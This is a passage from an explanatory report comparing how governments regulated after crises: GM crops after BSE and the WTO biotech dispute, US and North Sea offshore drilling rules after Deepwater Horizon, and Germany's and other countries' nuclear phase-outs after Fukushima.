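The United States had made a different choice before BSE was linked to human disease. In 1992 its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided to treat most GM foods like other foods, with voluntary consultation before sale. Planting a new GM crop still required clearance from federal agencies, but no group of states could delay it. An American moratorium would have required regulators or Congress to act against a crop that farmers were already growing.

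In 2000, campaigners found that taco shells sold in the United States contained traces of StarLink, a GM maize approved only as animal feed because of doubts about allergies. Companies recalled some 300 products, StarLink's maker withdrew the seed, and regulators stopped approving GM crops for animal feed alone. These measures tightened safety, but other GM crops were grown and sold as before.

The first American case of BSE was reported on 23 December 2003, in a dairy cow in Washington State that had been born in Canada. A week later the agriculture department banned meat from cattle too sick to walk and removed the riskiest tissues of older cattle from human food. Americans kept eating beef much as before, but dozens of countries closed their markets to US beef, and exports fell by about four-fifths in 2004. When Creekstone Farms, a Kansas meat company, offered to test every animal it slaughtered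 to regain Japanese customers, the department refused permission. Officials argued that such testing had no scientific justification, and other producers feared that consumers would come to expect it.

The United States suffered far less from BSE than Britain did, so the split over GM crops does not show that Americans are simply calmer about food. Britain had more than 180,000 infected cattle and a human epidemic that officials had called unlikely, while the United States had one infected cow and no human victims of its own beef. American reassurances about BSE had never been shown to be wrong, so the case is weak evidence of how Americans would have treated GM crops after a failure on the British scale.

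### The WTO ruling and the restrictions that remained

In May 2003 the United States and Canada began a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Argentina joined them. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology reported that American exporters had lost European sales, particularly of maize, because shipments usually contained varieties that the EU had not approved. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the US government also argued that the moratorium had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM products. Zambia had refused GM maize as food aid during a famine in 2002, partly because it feared for its exports to Europe.

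The EU denied that there had been a moratorium. The WTO panel found in September 2006 that there had been one from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the University of Reading's copy of *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006*. August 2003 is when the WTO set up the panel, so the finding does not mark the end of the moratorium. The ruling treated the EU-wide halt and the national bans separately:

- The EU had caused "undue delay" in its approval procedures, for 24 of the 27 products at issue, as Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system* reports.
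- Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed nine bans without basing them on a proper risk assessment. The panel found that there was enough evidence to carry one out, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law.

Both sides could claim that the panel had decided more than it had. *From 800 pages to 1* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2006) points out that the panel said in its interim report that it had not examined whether GM products were safe, or whether the EU had the right to require approval before sale. The panel also did not settle whether the precautionary principle was a general rule of international law. The EU could keep its approval system, but it had to reach decisions.

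Governments continued to deadlock over GM crops for cultivation. In 2015 the EU adopted a law that let member states ban growing an approved GM crop without claiming it was dangerous. They could instead cite land use, farm policy, or social and economic effects. This avoided the weakness that had caused the national bans to fail at the WTO. By October 2015, 17 countries had opted out for their whole territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom had done so for some of their regions.

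Spain did not opt out. Its farmers had grown GM maize since 1998, mainly in the Ebro valley, where a caterpillar called the European corn borer damages ordinary maize. Most of the crop went into animal feed, so supermarkets had little reason to object. When Spain found its first case of BSE in November 2000, beef sales collapsed, but the government did not ban GM maize. The area planted with it reached about 137,000 hectares in 2013, by far the largest in the EU, and has since fallen by more than half.

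European restrictions also displaced GM cultivation abroad. European farmers outside Spain and Portugal grow almost no GM crops, but the livestock industry depends on GM harvests from North and South America. The EU has continued to import tens of millions of tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year for animal feed, most of it GM. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on this feed need no GM label.

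The newest rules concern plants altered by new genomic techniques, such as gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The EU's top court ruled in 2018 that the existing GM law covered them. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, for a more permissive law, as Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports. The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026).

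The law treats edited plants much like ordinary crops if their changes are limited and could also have come from conventional breeding. Other edited plants still need GM-style approval, and The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* notes that member states may ban their cultivation. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, the traits of the 1996 soybean and the Spanish maize, cannot use the easier route. Thirty years after the dispute began, the EU has eased its rules mainly for plants unlike those people first objected to.

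### Why Europe and the United States diverged

The American political scientist David Vogel sees the split over GM crops as part of a wider reversal. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of his argument, American health and environmental standards were usually stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, but since about 1990 new European rules have usually been stricter. Vogel attributes the change partly to regulatory failures, of which BSE was the most damaging, and partly to new political pressures and the EU's growing role. After such a failure, voters also doubt official assurances about other risks, and politicians gain by being cautious.

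The BSE explanation fits the order of events between 1996 and 1999, but Europe had begun to diverge from the United States earlier. Denmark passed a law on gene technology in 1986, when West Germany's Greens were already campaigning against the technology. In 1990 the EU made approval compulsory before any GM organism could be released or sold. This earlier conflict had nothing to do with human deaths from BSE, so the disease better explains why approvals stopped than why Europe required them.

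Vogel's argument also predicts that the countries hit hardest by BSE should have turned most sharply against GM crops. They did not.

| Country | BSE in its cattle by mid-1999 | Response to GM crops |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 170,000 cases | Government favoured them, industry agreed to delay planting |
| France | Dozens of cases | Pledged to block approvals |
| Italy | Two imported animals | Pledged to block approvals |
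| Greece | None | Pledged to block approvals |
| Austria | None | Banned GM maize in 1997 |
| Spain | None | Grew GM maize from 1998 |
| United States | None | Grew GM crops on a large scale |

The British government did not join the blocking group even though, as the Commission told the European Court of Justice, 99.7 per cent of confirmed BSE cases had occurred in the United Kingdom. Vogel's argument can still hold if the damage to trust spread across the shared European food market. People in Italy and Greece had also heard official assurances about imported beef. But that version of the argument cannot explain why Spain behaved differently from Greece.

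Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins gave a better account of such differences in *Technological Revolution Meets Policy and the Market* (2003) by looking at which groups could organise. In Europe, consumer and environmental campaigns split the producers and isolated the biotechnology companies, because retailers and food manufacturers had brands to protect and little to gain from GM ingredients. In the United States, seed companies, farmers and food manufacturers mostly stayed on the same side. The EU's structure also favoured stricter rules, because a few countries could ban a product first, and the EU then had to tighten its own rules to keep a single market.

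Spain fits this account, since its maize growers gained from the crop and sold it to feed mills instead of supermarkets. British retailers' withdrawal of GM ingredients while the government still supported the technology fits too. But the retailers changed sides because their customers were worried, and Bernauer and Meins's coalitions do not by themselves explain why that worry grew so quickly after 1996. Vogel's account of BSE does, so the two explanations work better together.

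In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, compared how Britain, Germany and the United States decide what counts as good evidence. She called these habits "civic epistemologies". Americans tend to trust numbers that have survived open argument between opponents. Germans look for agreement in committees that represent different parts of society. The British have relied more on the judgement of experienced people in public service, whom BSE discredited.

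Her account helps to explain what Britain did next. Britain ran large field trials from 1999 to 2003 to compare weeds and insects in GM and ordinary fields, and held a national public debate. GM beet and rapeseed were worse for wildlife than ordinary crops, while GM maize was better. The government approved the maize in principle in 2004, but its maker, Bayer, gave up on it, and no GM crop reached British farms commercially. National habits of judging evidence change slowly, however, so they cannot easily explain why British shoppers bought GM tomato paste in 1996 but supermarkets rejected GM ingredients three years later.

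### Was Europe more cautious in general?

GM crops may be a misleading example, because scholars often pick them to show that Europe is cautious. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tried to remove this bias by drawing 100 risks at random from 2,878 distinct risks listed in academic and other publications. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 if the rules were equal or impossible to compare. They also calculated scores weighted by their confidence in each judgement.

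| Score (positive means Europe was stricter) | Weighted by confidence | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all 100 risks, 1970–2004 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Average for the nine food and farming risks | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Change from 1970–74 to 2000–04, all risks | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Neither overall average differs significantly from zero. Europe became relatively stricter after about 1990, as Vogel said, but only slightly. The unweighted change of 0.12 is equivalent to six of the 100 risks moving from stricter American rules to stricter European ones while the rest did not change. Over the whole period, Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14.

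These results are strong evidence against the idea that Europeans are generally more cautious, but weaker evidence against Vogel's claim. Hammitt and colleagues gave every risk the same weight, so a minor workplace hazard counted as much as GM food. They scored all the rules in force, including strict American ones from the 1970s, whereas Vogel's claim concerns rules adopted after 1990. They also scored what the rules said, not how well anyone enforced them. For 12 of the risks they found no information on either side and recorded a tie, which pulled the averages towards zero.

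Caution can vary widely even within a single subject such as BSE. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, found the United States more precautionary than Europe about the disease's possible spread through blood. In 1999 the FDA advised blood banks to turn away anyone who had spent six months or more in Britain between 1980 and 1996, although nobody had yet confirmed a case of infection by transfusion. Britain reported the first probable case in December 2003.

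## Offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US government stopped deepwater drilling, while Britain, Norway and Brazil continued it. This reversed the pattern of the dispute over GM crops, in which European governments restricted a technology that the United States kept using.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from Transocean, was finishing an exploration well in the Gulf of Mexico, in about 1,500 metres of water. The cement at the bottom of the well did not keep out oil and gas, and the crew misread a pressure test that showed the problem. Gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The last barrier, a stack of valves and blades on the seabed called the blowout preventer, failed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. BP did not stop the flow until 15 July.

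Nobody measured the spill directly, and the estimates varied widely. For weeks officials spoke of 5,000 barrels a day, but the government later put the total at 4.9 million barrels, including some 800,000 that BP collected at the well. The news agency AP, in *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026), and the European Commission both mistakenly describe roughly the full total as having entered the sea. BP's fine depended on how much oil had reached the Gulf. In court, BP argued for 2.45 million barrels and the government for 4.19 million. In 2015 the judge settled on 3.19 million.

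### The moratorium and the courts

Three weeks before the accident, President Obama had proposed opening new areas to drilling, including parts of the Atlantic coast. On 28 May 2010 his interior secretary, Ken Salazar, imposed a six-month moratorium on new wells in water more than 500 feet (about 150 metres) deep. The moratorium also stopped work on 33 wells already under way.

Veto players had more influence over the moratorium than expected, given that Salazar did not need Congress to impose it. Companies that supplied the rigs, led by Hornbeck Offshore Services, challenged it in court. On 22 June, Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, blocked it in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010). According to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010), a summary of the case, he found no evidence that Salazar had considered alternatives or balanced safety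 against the policy of making leases available for development.

The two sides disagreed about how much one failure revealed about other rigs. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, a lawyer for the environmental group compared the moratorium to grounding all 747s after a crash until investigators found the cause. Feldman also used aircraft as an example, but argued that one dangerous plane did not make them all dangerous. The case for a pause was strong in June 2010, because nobody yet knew why the blowout preventer had failed and other rigs relied on similar equipment. But Salazar had based the ban on water depth and had not explained how his limit related to the risk.

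On 8 July an appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium. Four days later Salazar issued a new one, based on the type of blowout preventer a rig used, and explained it at greater length. It stopped largely the same rigs. Feldman later held the Interior Department in contempt for imposing it, as ELR reports, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2012 because his injunction had not forbidden a new order.

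Salazar lifted the new moratorium on 12 October 2010, seven weeks early, after his department had issued stricter drilling rules. Companies then had to show that they could contain a blowout before they could get a permit, and the first permit for a well of the kind he had banned did not come until 28 February 2011. By then, most deepwater drilling in the Gulf had been stopped for nine months. The lawsuit led Salazar to give better reasons for the moratorium, but it allowed hardly any rigs to resume drilling.

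### American rules since 2010

Before the accident, a single agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and policed safety. According to AP, a 2008 report by the Interior Department's inspector general found that agency employees had accepted gifts from the companies they regulated. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar broke up the agency in 2010 and 2011. One new bureau handled leasing, another collected revenue, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety.

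In October 2010 the department also required every offshore operator to run a safety and environmental management system, or SEMS, with written procedures for finding and controlling hazards. A well-control rule issued in April 2016 set tougher standards for well design and blowout preventers. The House passed an offshore safety bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it, so most of the reforms were regulations and departmental orders, which a later administration could change without Congress.

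The well-control rule has since changed with the party in power. The first Trump administration revised it in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened it again in 2023. BSEE's description of the 2019 revision has changed too. In 2023 BSEE said the revision had "weakened certain safety provisions", whereas in its notice in the Federal Register (2026) it stresses that the revision left most of the 2016 rule unchanged, though both descriptions can be true.

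That notice, from February 2026, proposes loosening the rule further. Operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, and would have to send BSEE the qualifications of their independent inspectors only if it asked. Harvard EELP's timeline of the changes, *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, correctly presents the proposal as a relaxation of the rule, but the relaxation is slight. BSEE estimates that it would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years.

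On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, merged BSEE, the offshore safety regulator, with the leasing bureau. His order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection separate and leaves the safety regulations in force. According to the order, the root causes of the disaster were mainly failures by companies, not the way the old agency was organised. But the presidential commission on the accident had also found the agency's oversight inadequate, and had recommended a safety regulator with more independence from leasing. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson 2026) reports that people who investigated the regulators at the time have warned that the merger could weaken oversight.

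In August 2026, the department also proposed easing a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in Arctic waters (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). BSEE (2025), however, listed a planned update to SEMS that would add risk-management strategies and cover cybersecurity.

### Responses in other countries

| Jurisdiction | Before the accident | Within about a year | Ten years after |
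|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Plans to open new areas | Deepwater drilling stopped for nine months, then stricter rules | Gulf output above its earlier peak, some rules eased |
| United Kingdom | Goal-based safety rules | More inspections and a review | Same approach, adapted to EU law |
| Norway | Goal-based safety rules | Drilling under new deepwater licences held back | Same approach, new areas open |
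| European Union | No common law on offshore safety | Commission urged a pause, without success | Directive on offshore safety |
| Canada | No drilling under way in Arctic waters | Review of Arctic drilling, other deepwater drilling continued | No new Arctic offshore licences |
| Brazil | Rapid deepwater expansion | Expansion continued | Most oil from deepwater fields |

Britain also had a deepwater exploration area, west of Shetland. In June 2010 the government doubled environmental inspections of drilling rigs but did not stop drilling. A House of Commons committee rejected a moratorium in January 2011, partly because of its likely effect on jobs and energy supply. Later that year, an independent review led by the engineer Geoffrey Maitland recommended improvements within the existing system.

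Norway was slightly more cautious. Its oil minister, Terje Riis-Johansen, said in June 2010 that he would allow no drilling under new deepwater licences until the country understood what had happened in the Gulf. Companies with existing licences kept drilling. The next licensing round went ahead, and its winners received their licences in April 2011.

The European Commission's energy commissioner, Günther Oettinger, urged governments in July 2010 to hold off approving risky new wells, but each government controlled drilling in its own waters. In October, the European Parliament voted against calling for a moratorium. A few governments had been able to keep GM crops off the whole EU market by withholding their votes, but opponents of drilling could not block a British well this way because it did not need EU approval.

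In 2011 the European Commission proposed a safety regulation that would have applied directly in every member state. Britain and the oil industry objected that this would disrupt systems that already worked, and in June 2013 the EU instead adopted Directive 2013/30/EU, which left governments to write their own rules. The directive requires operators to submit a report on major hazards before they start work, and the authority that judges safety must be independent of the one that grants licences. Britain already had similar rules. According to a UK government review (2020), the government chose "the least burdensome approach" to the directive while keeping existing levels of protection. Norway, which is outside the EU, declined to adopt it.

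In Canada, oil companies had been asking the National Energy Board to relax a requirement for Arctic wells. Companies had to be able to drill a relief well, which stops a blowout from below, in the same season. The board dropped its hearing on the request and began a wider review of Arctic drilling. The review included the Pembina Institute's *Comparing the Arctic Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling Regulatory Regimes*, which covers five countries' rules. In December 2011 the board kept the requirement but said it would consider equally effective methods. Meanwhile, Chevron drilled a well off Newfoundland in deeper water than BP's, under extra supervision. Canada stopped issuing Arctic offshore licences in 2016, but more because of climate policy and co-operation with Obama than because of the blowout.

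A few years before the blowout, Brazil had found giant oilfields beneath a layer of salt under the deep Atlantic. In September 2010, with the American moratorium still in force, the state-controlled company Petrobras sold about $70 billion of shares to pay for developing them. Brazil responded much more harshly to an accident in its own waters. When a Chevron well leaked about 3,000 barrels off Rio de Janeiro in November 2011, the regulator suspended the company's drilling in the country, although the leak was roughly a thousandth the size of the Deepwater Horizon spill.

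Of these governments, only the American one stopped wells that companies were already drilling. It had the strongest reasons to do so, since oil was washing up on its coast and its own regulator had approved the well that blew out. It also had strong reasons to let drilling resume. The Gulf supplied nearly a third of American crude oil, and politicians from both parties in Louisiana, the state worst affected by the spill, opposed the moratorium because it threatened jobs. By 2016 the Gulf was producing more oil than in 2009, its previous record year. Japan likewise resumed nuclear generation after its own accident.

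### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

Regulators in Britain and Norway had another reason to let drilling continue. They had already abandoned the kind of regulation that many people blamed for the American disaster.

Prescriptive rules tell a company what equipment to use or which steps to take. For example, the 2023 American well-control rule requires that a remotely operated underwater vehicle be able to open and close each shear ram, the blades of a blowout preventer (*New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October*, Offshore magazine). An inspector can give a yes-or-no answer on whether equipment meets this requirement.

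Goal-based rules set a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. A British operator must make the risk of a major accident "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It explains its reasoning in a "safety case" for each installation and must update that document every five years, according to *Lessons from the North Sea*. If the company thinks one set of shear rams is enough, it has to explain why, and the regulator can reject the safety case.

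Norway and Britain had both changed their offshore safety rules after disasters of their own. Norway moved towards rules that set goals in the 1980s, after the Alexander L. Kielland platform capsized and killed 123 people. Britain introduced safety cases after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, as its safety regulator, HSE, recounts. Both countries had also taken responsibility for safety away from the officials who promoted oil production. Oil & Gas Journal's *Principles of safety policy under review after oil spill* contrasts this separation in Norway with the United States, where one agency did both.

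The Deepwater Horizon blowout could easily be seen as a warning against the American regulatory system. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* describes calls for the United States to adopt something closer to safety cases. The Norwegian company DNV recommended a similar change, though it also sold risk-management services.

The Deepwater Horizon blowout was weaker evidence for the North Sea's goal-based approach than its defenders suggested. The blowout happened under prescriptive rules, but that does not show that a goal-based regulator would have prevented it. In May 2010, a month after the blowout, the oil company Statoil lost control of a well at Norway's Gullfaks C platform, and the Norwegian regulator later concluded that only chance had averted a disaster.

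The United States then adopted ideas from North Sea regulation while keeping its own rules. Weaver (2014), in *The Role of the Regulator*, says SEMS imitates many of the principles behind safety cases. The main difference is that a British regulator must accept a safety case before the installation can operate, whereas an American operator does not need BSEE to approve its SEMS programme.

Bennear (2015), in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, found that the American, British and Norwegian systems were converging on the same mix of strict liability for damage, prescriptive rules, and requirements for companies to manage their own risks. The countries adopted these elements at different times, mostly after accidents in their own waters. That helps explain why the same blowout led to major reforms in the United States but only small changes in the North Sea.

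### What the safety data show

It is hard to tell from accident statistics which system is safer, because the worst accidents are so rare. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by a former American offshore regulator, points out that companies drilled 25,000 wells in US federal waters in the 25 years before 2010 without a single death from loss of well control. When no event occurs in *n* independent trials, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the risk is about 3/*n*. For 25,000 wells this is 0.00012, or one fatal blowout per 8,300 wells. Even that record could not rule out a risk high enough to produce three such accidents in 25 years. Norway and Britain drilled far fewer wells, so a clean record there would be weaker evidence of safety.

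National death rates have a similar problem, because a single accident can change them sharply from one year to the next. Bud's Offshore Energy reports that offshore workers in Norway, Britain, the United States and Brazil worked between 41 and 51 million hours per country in 2020. At the American total of 50.4 million hours, an accident that killed 11 people would raise that year's rate by about 22 deaths per 100 million hours and leave the rates for the years before and after unchanged.

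Injuries and leaks are common enough to compare, but they measure different risks and can change sharply while the rules stay the same. Hazards, a British magazine on workplace safety, reports that the rate of major injuries offshore rose from 106 to 188 per 100,000 workers between 2008/09 and 2009/10, and spills of oil and gas rose from 61 to 85. The official responsible for offshore safety at HSE had recently praised the British system to the American presidential commission. The injury figures excluded 17 deaths in travel to and from installations. Vinnem (2023) explains in *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels* that offshore fatality statistics combine everyday work accidents, major disasters and transport accidents, so a country's ranking can depend on which of these the authorities count.

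Bennear found theoretical support for making companies manage their own risks, but little data to test the approach. The available data cast doubt on the claim that this approach is safer than prescriptive rules.

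## Countries that gave up nuclear power after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 led Germany, Switzerland, Italy, Belgium and Taiwan to give up their reactors or their plans for new ones. Most of them had argued over such a step for years before the accident. By late 2026, only Germany of the five had neither working reactors nor any plan to return to nuclear power.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The working reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat. About fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded most of the diesel generators that powered the cooling pumps. The water rose to roughly 14 metres, more than twice the height the plant's designers had allowed for. Three reactors melted down, hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. The earthquake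 and tsunami killed over 18,000 people. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the plant, but more than 2,000 people in Fukushima prefecture, most of them elderly, died from the strain of evacuation and displacement.

### Germany's decision

Germany's 2002 exit law banned new nuclear plants and gave each existing reactor an allowance of electricity it could still generate. The allowances totaled about 2,620 billion kilowatt-hours, or roughly 32 years of operation per reactor. Companies could transfer them from older plants to newer ones, so the law set no closing dates, and 2022 was only the expected end of nuclear generation.

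In October 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats raised the limits on how much electricity Germany's reactors could generate, which added eight years of operation for the seven oldest reactors and 14 for the other ten. The coalition had lost its majority in the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, and passed the extension without the chamber's consent. Several states led by Social Democrats asked the Constitutional Court to strike it down. When the tsunami hit Fukushima, the extension had been in force for three months and the case was still open.

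Opponents of nuclear power had already mobilised before the disaster. On 12 March, the day after the earthquake, tens of thousands of people formed a human chain from the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant to Stuttgart to protest against the extension of reactor lifetimes. They had planned the protest weeks earlier.

On 14 March Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day she and the leaders of the states with nuclear plants agreed to take the seven oldest reactors offline for the same period. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service after technical faults. Ministers ordered the shutdowns without asking parliament, using a clause that lets regulators stop a dangerous plant. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the order to stop the Biblis plant had been unlawful, partly because officials had not given the operator a hearing first, but by then Biblis had closed for good. The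 court ruling against the American drilling moratorium also failed to get the industry working again.

Elections probably influenced the timing of the suspension. According to leaked minutes, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, told business leaders on the day of Merkel's announcement that the coming state elections explained it. He said the minutes misreported him. On 27 March the Christian Democrats lost power in Baden-Württemberg, which they had governed since 1953 and whose premier had been a leading advocate of longer reactor lives. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24.2 per cent and soon had their first state premier. The defeat, which came after the suspension, made it much harder for Merkel to return to the 2010 policy.

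Merkel had meanwhile asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a standing panel of technical experts, examined how all 17 reactors would cope with earthquakes, floods, power cuts and aircraft crashes. In mid-May it reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, and found no need to close them at once. Aircraft crashes were a weak point, as the operators of four older reactors had not shown that the reactors could withstand the crash of even a small plane.

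Merkel appointed 17 people to the Ethics Commission on a Safe Energy Supply, including clergy, social scientists, a trade union leader and the head of the chemical company BASF, but no nuclear engineer. On 30 May the commission advised that Germany could phase out nuclear power within ten years. Some members argued that no calculation of probabilities could justify risking harm that had no clear limits in space or time. Others weighed nuclear power against the alternatives and concluded that Germany had less dangerous ways to generate electricity. The commission acknowledged that Fukushima had changed how people perceived the risk but had not changed the risk itself.

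The engineers had judged how much stress German reactors could withstand, and the ethics commission had judged whether the country should accept the remaining danger, so their advice was compatible. Merkel, a physicist who had defended nuclear power for years, followed the ethics commission.

On 30 June 2011 the Bundestag passed the phase-out by 513 votes to 79, with eight abstentions. The Social Democrats and Greens voted for it alongside the parties that had extended reactor lives eight months earlier. Most of the votes against came from the Left party, which wanted a faster and more secure exit. The Bundesrat also let the law through, so none of Germany's usual veto players blocked it.

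| | 2002 law | 2010 extension | 2011 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each reactor | Electricity allowance | Larger allowance | The 2002 allowance and a fixed final date |
| Most of the oldest reactors expected to stop | By about 2012 | Around 2020 | 2011 |
| Last reactor expected to stop | About 2022 | Mid-2030s | End of 2022 |

The new law was similar to the 2002 one, but it closed eight reactors at once and set fixed dates for the rest. The working paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2020) describes it as a return to "a version of the original plan".

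Germany's Constitutional Court also treated the 2002 and 2010 laws differently. In December 2016 it upheld the phase-out but ruled that the state owed RWE and Vattenfall compensation because the fixed shutdown dates prevented them from using up their 2002 allowances. The state owed the industry nothing for the extra allowances granted in 2010, except for money that companies had invested in their plants during the few months when they could count on the extension. The four nuclear utilities settled in 2021 for €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.43 billion of this and dropped a claim for about €4.7 billion before an international tribunal.

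Germany had three reactors left in 2022, when Russia cut gas supplies to Europe after invading Ukraine. The Free Democrats, in government with the Social Democrats and Greens, wanted to run them longer, while the Greens wanted to keep to the shutdown deadline as far as possible. Chancellor Olaf Scholz imposed a compromise extension of three and a half months, and the last reactors shut down on 15 April 2023.

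Public opinion has since shifted. In a March 2025 poll, 55 per cent of Germans favoured restarting closed reactors, although only 32 per cent wanted new ones. Restarting gets harder every year because the owners are dismantling the plants. In October 2025 engineers blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, less than four years after its last reactor shut down.

### Was the German exit worth its cost?

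Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) found in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* that coal plants and net imports replaced most of Germany's lost nuclear output. They estimated that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from fossil fuels shortened people's lives.

To estimate what would have happened without the closures, the economists trained a machine-learning model on records from 2010 to 2017, including hourly demand, weather and fuel prices. The model predicted how much electricity each power plant would generate each hour if the closed reactors were still running and if they were not. The economists used the difference to calculate the extra pollution around each plant, the deaths it would cause, and the value of preventing those deaths.

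The figure most often repeated, 1,100 additional deaths a year, comes from the working paper. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* gives that paper's total cost as $12.2 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion was the cost of air pollution, or nearly $8 million per death. The total was about €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates, well above the range in the version eventually published.

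According to the working paper, Germany's coal plants generated about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, and net exports of electricity rose from 3.5 to 33.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52.1 to 112.5 gigawatts. Defenders of the exit conclude that wind and solar power replaced the reactors. But if the reactors had stayed open, the same wind and solar power could have replaced coal. Jarvis and colleagues measured this missed reduction in coal power, so the statistics don't contradict their study.

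The economists' estimate assumes that Germany would have built as much renewable power without the nuclear exit. Defenders of the exit doubt this, because reactors compete with wind and solar plants for customers, and a firm exit gave investors a reason to build. Government targets support the economists' assumption. The 2010 energy plan that extended reactor lives already aimed to get 35 per cent of electricity from renewables by 2020, and the government kept that target when it reversed the extension. The country then reached about 45 per cent, but nobody knows how much of the amount above the target was due to the exit.

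The study also assumes that the closed reactors would otherwise have run until at least 2017, as the 2010 extension allowed. Under the 2002 law, most of the eight reactors closed in 2011 would have stopped by about 2012. The €3 billion to €8 billion is therefore a fair estimate of what Germany lost by not keeping its reactors, but it overstates what the 2011 decision cost compared with the 2002 plan.

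On the other side of the account is the risk of an accident. Closing reactors saves more than it costs if

*N* × *p* × *C* > *K*

where *N* is the number of reactors, *p* the yearly chance of a severe accident at each, *C* the cost of an accident and *K* the yearly cost of closing them. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima, so a crude value for *p* is 1 in 7,250. For eight reactors and the lowest estimate of €3 billion a year, *C* would have to exceed €2.7 trillion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about €175 billion. On these figures the closures were a bad bargain, even though the Chernobyl reactor, with its much more dangerous design, counts towards the accident rate.

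Defenders of the German exit reply that Fukushima was lucky because the wind blew most of the fallout over the Pacific, while German reactors stood close to large cities. A 1992 study for the German economics ministry put the damage from a worst-case accident at more than 10 trillion marks, about €5.5 trillion. That figure would justify the exit if its cost were at the lower end of the published range, but not at the upper end. An average accident would also do far less damage. The ethics commission members who refused to multiply probabilities by damage would reject this calculation altogether.

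Waste is a weaker argument for Germany's exit when judged by quantity. The exit stopped the stock of spent fuel from growing, but the country still has to store decades' worth of it and has not chosen a site. Defenders say that setting an end date for nuclear power at least made it possible to agree on a search for a site, because opponents no longer feared that a repository would help keep reactors open.

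Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which more than 81 per cent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. They suggest that people overestimate the risk of nuclear accidents and hardly notice deaths from air pollution.

### Switzerland, Italy, Belgium and Taiwan

| Jurisdiction | Before the accident | Within about a year | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17 reactors, lives extended in 2010 | Phase-out law, eight reactors closed | No working reactors, no plan to return |
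| Switzerland | Five reactors, applications for more | Decision not to replace them | Four reactors, repeal of building ban awaits a vote |
| Italy | No reactors, plan to build | Voters rejected the plan | Law preparing a return, no reactor authorised |
| Belgium | Seven reactors, phase-out law of 2003 | Return to the 2003 timetable | Two reactors running, phase-out repealed |
| Taiwan | Six reactors, two under construction | Decision not to extend reactor lives | No working reactors, restart under review |

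Switzerland suspended applications for new plants three days after the earthquake. In May 2011 its government decided to let the five existing reactors run for as long as they were safe, but not to replace them. An initiative by the Greens would have limited every reactor to 45 years and closed three in 2017, but 54.2 per cent of voters rejected it in November 2016. Six months later 58.2 per cent approved an energy law that banned new nuclear plants. As in 1990, the Swiss were willing to forgo new reactors but not to close working ones. The only reactor closed since is Mühleberg, which its owner shut in 2019 for commercial reasons.

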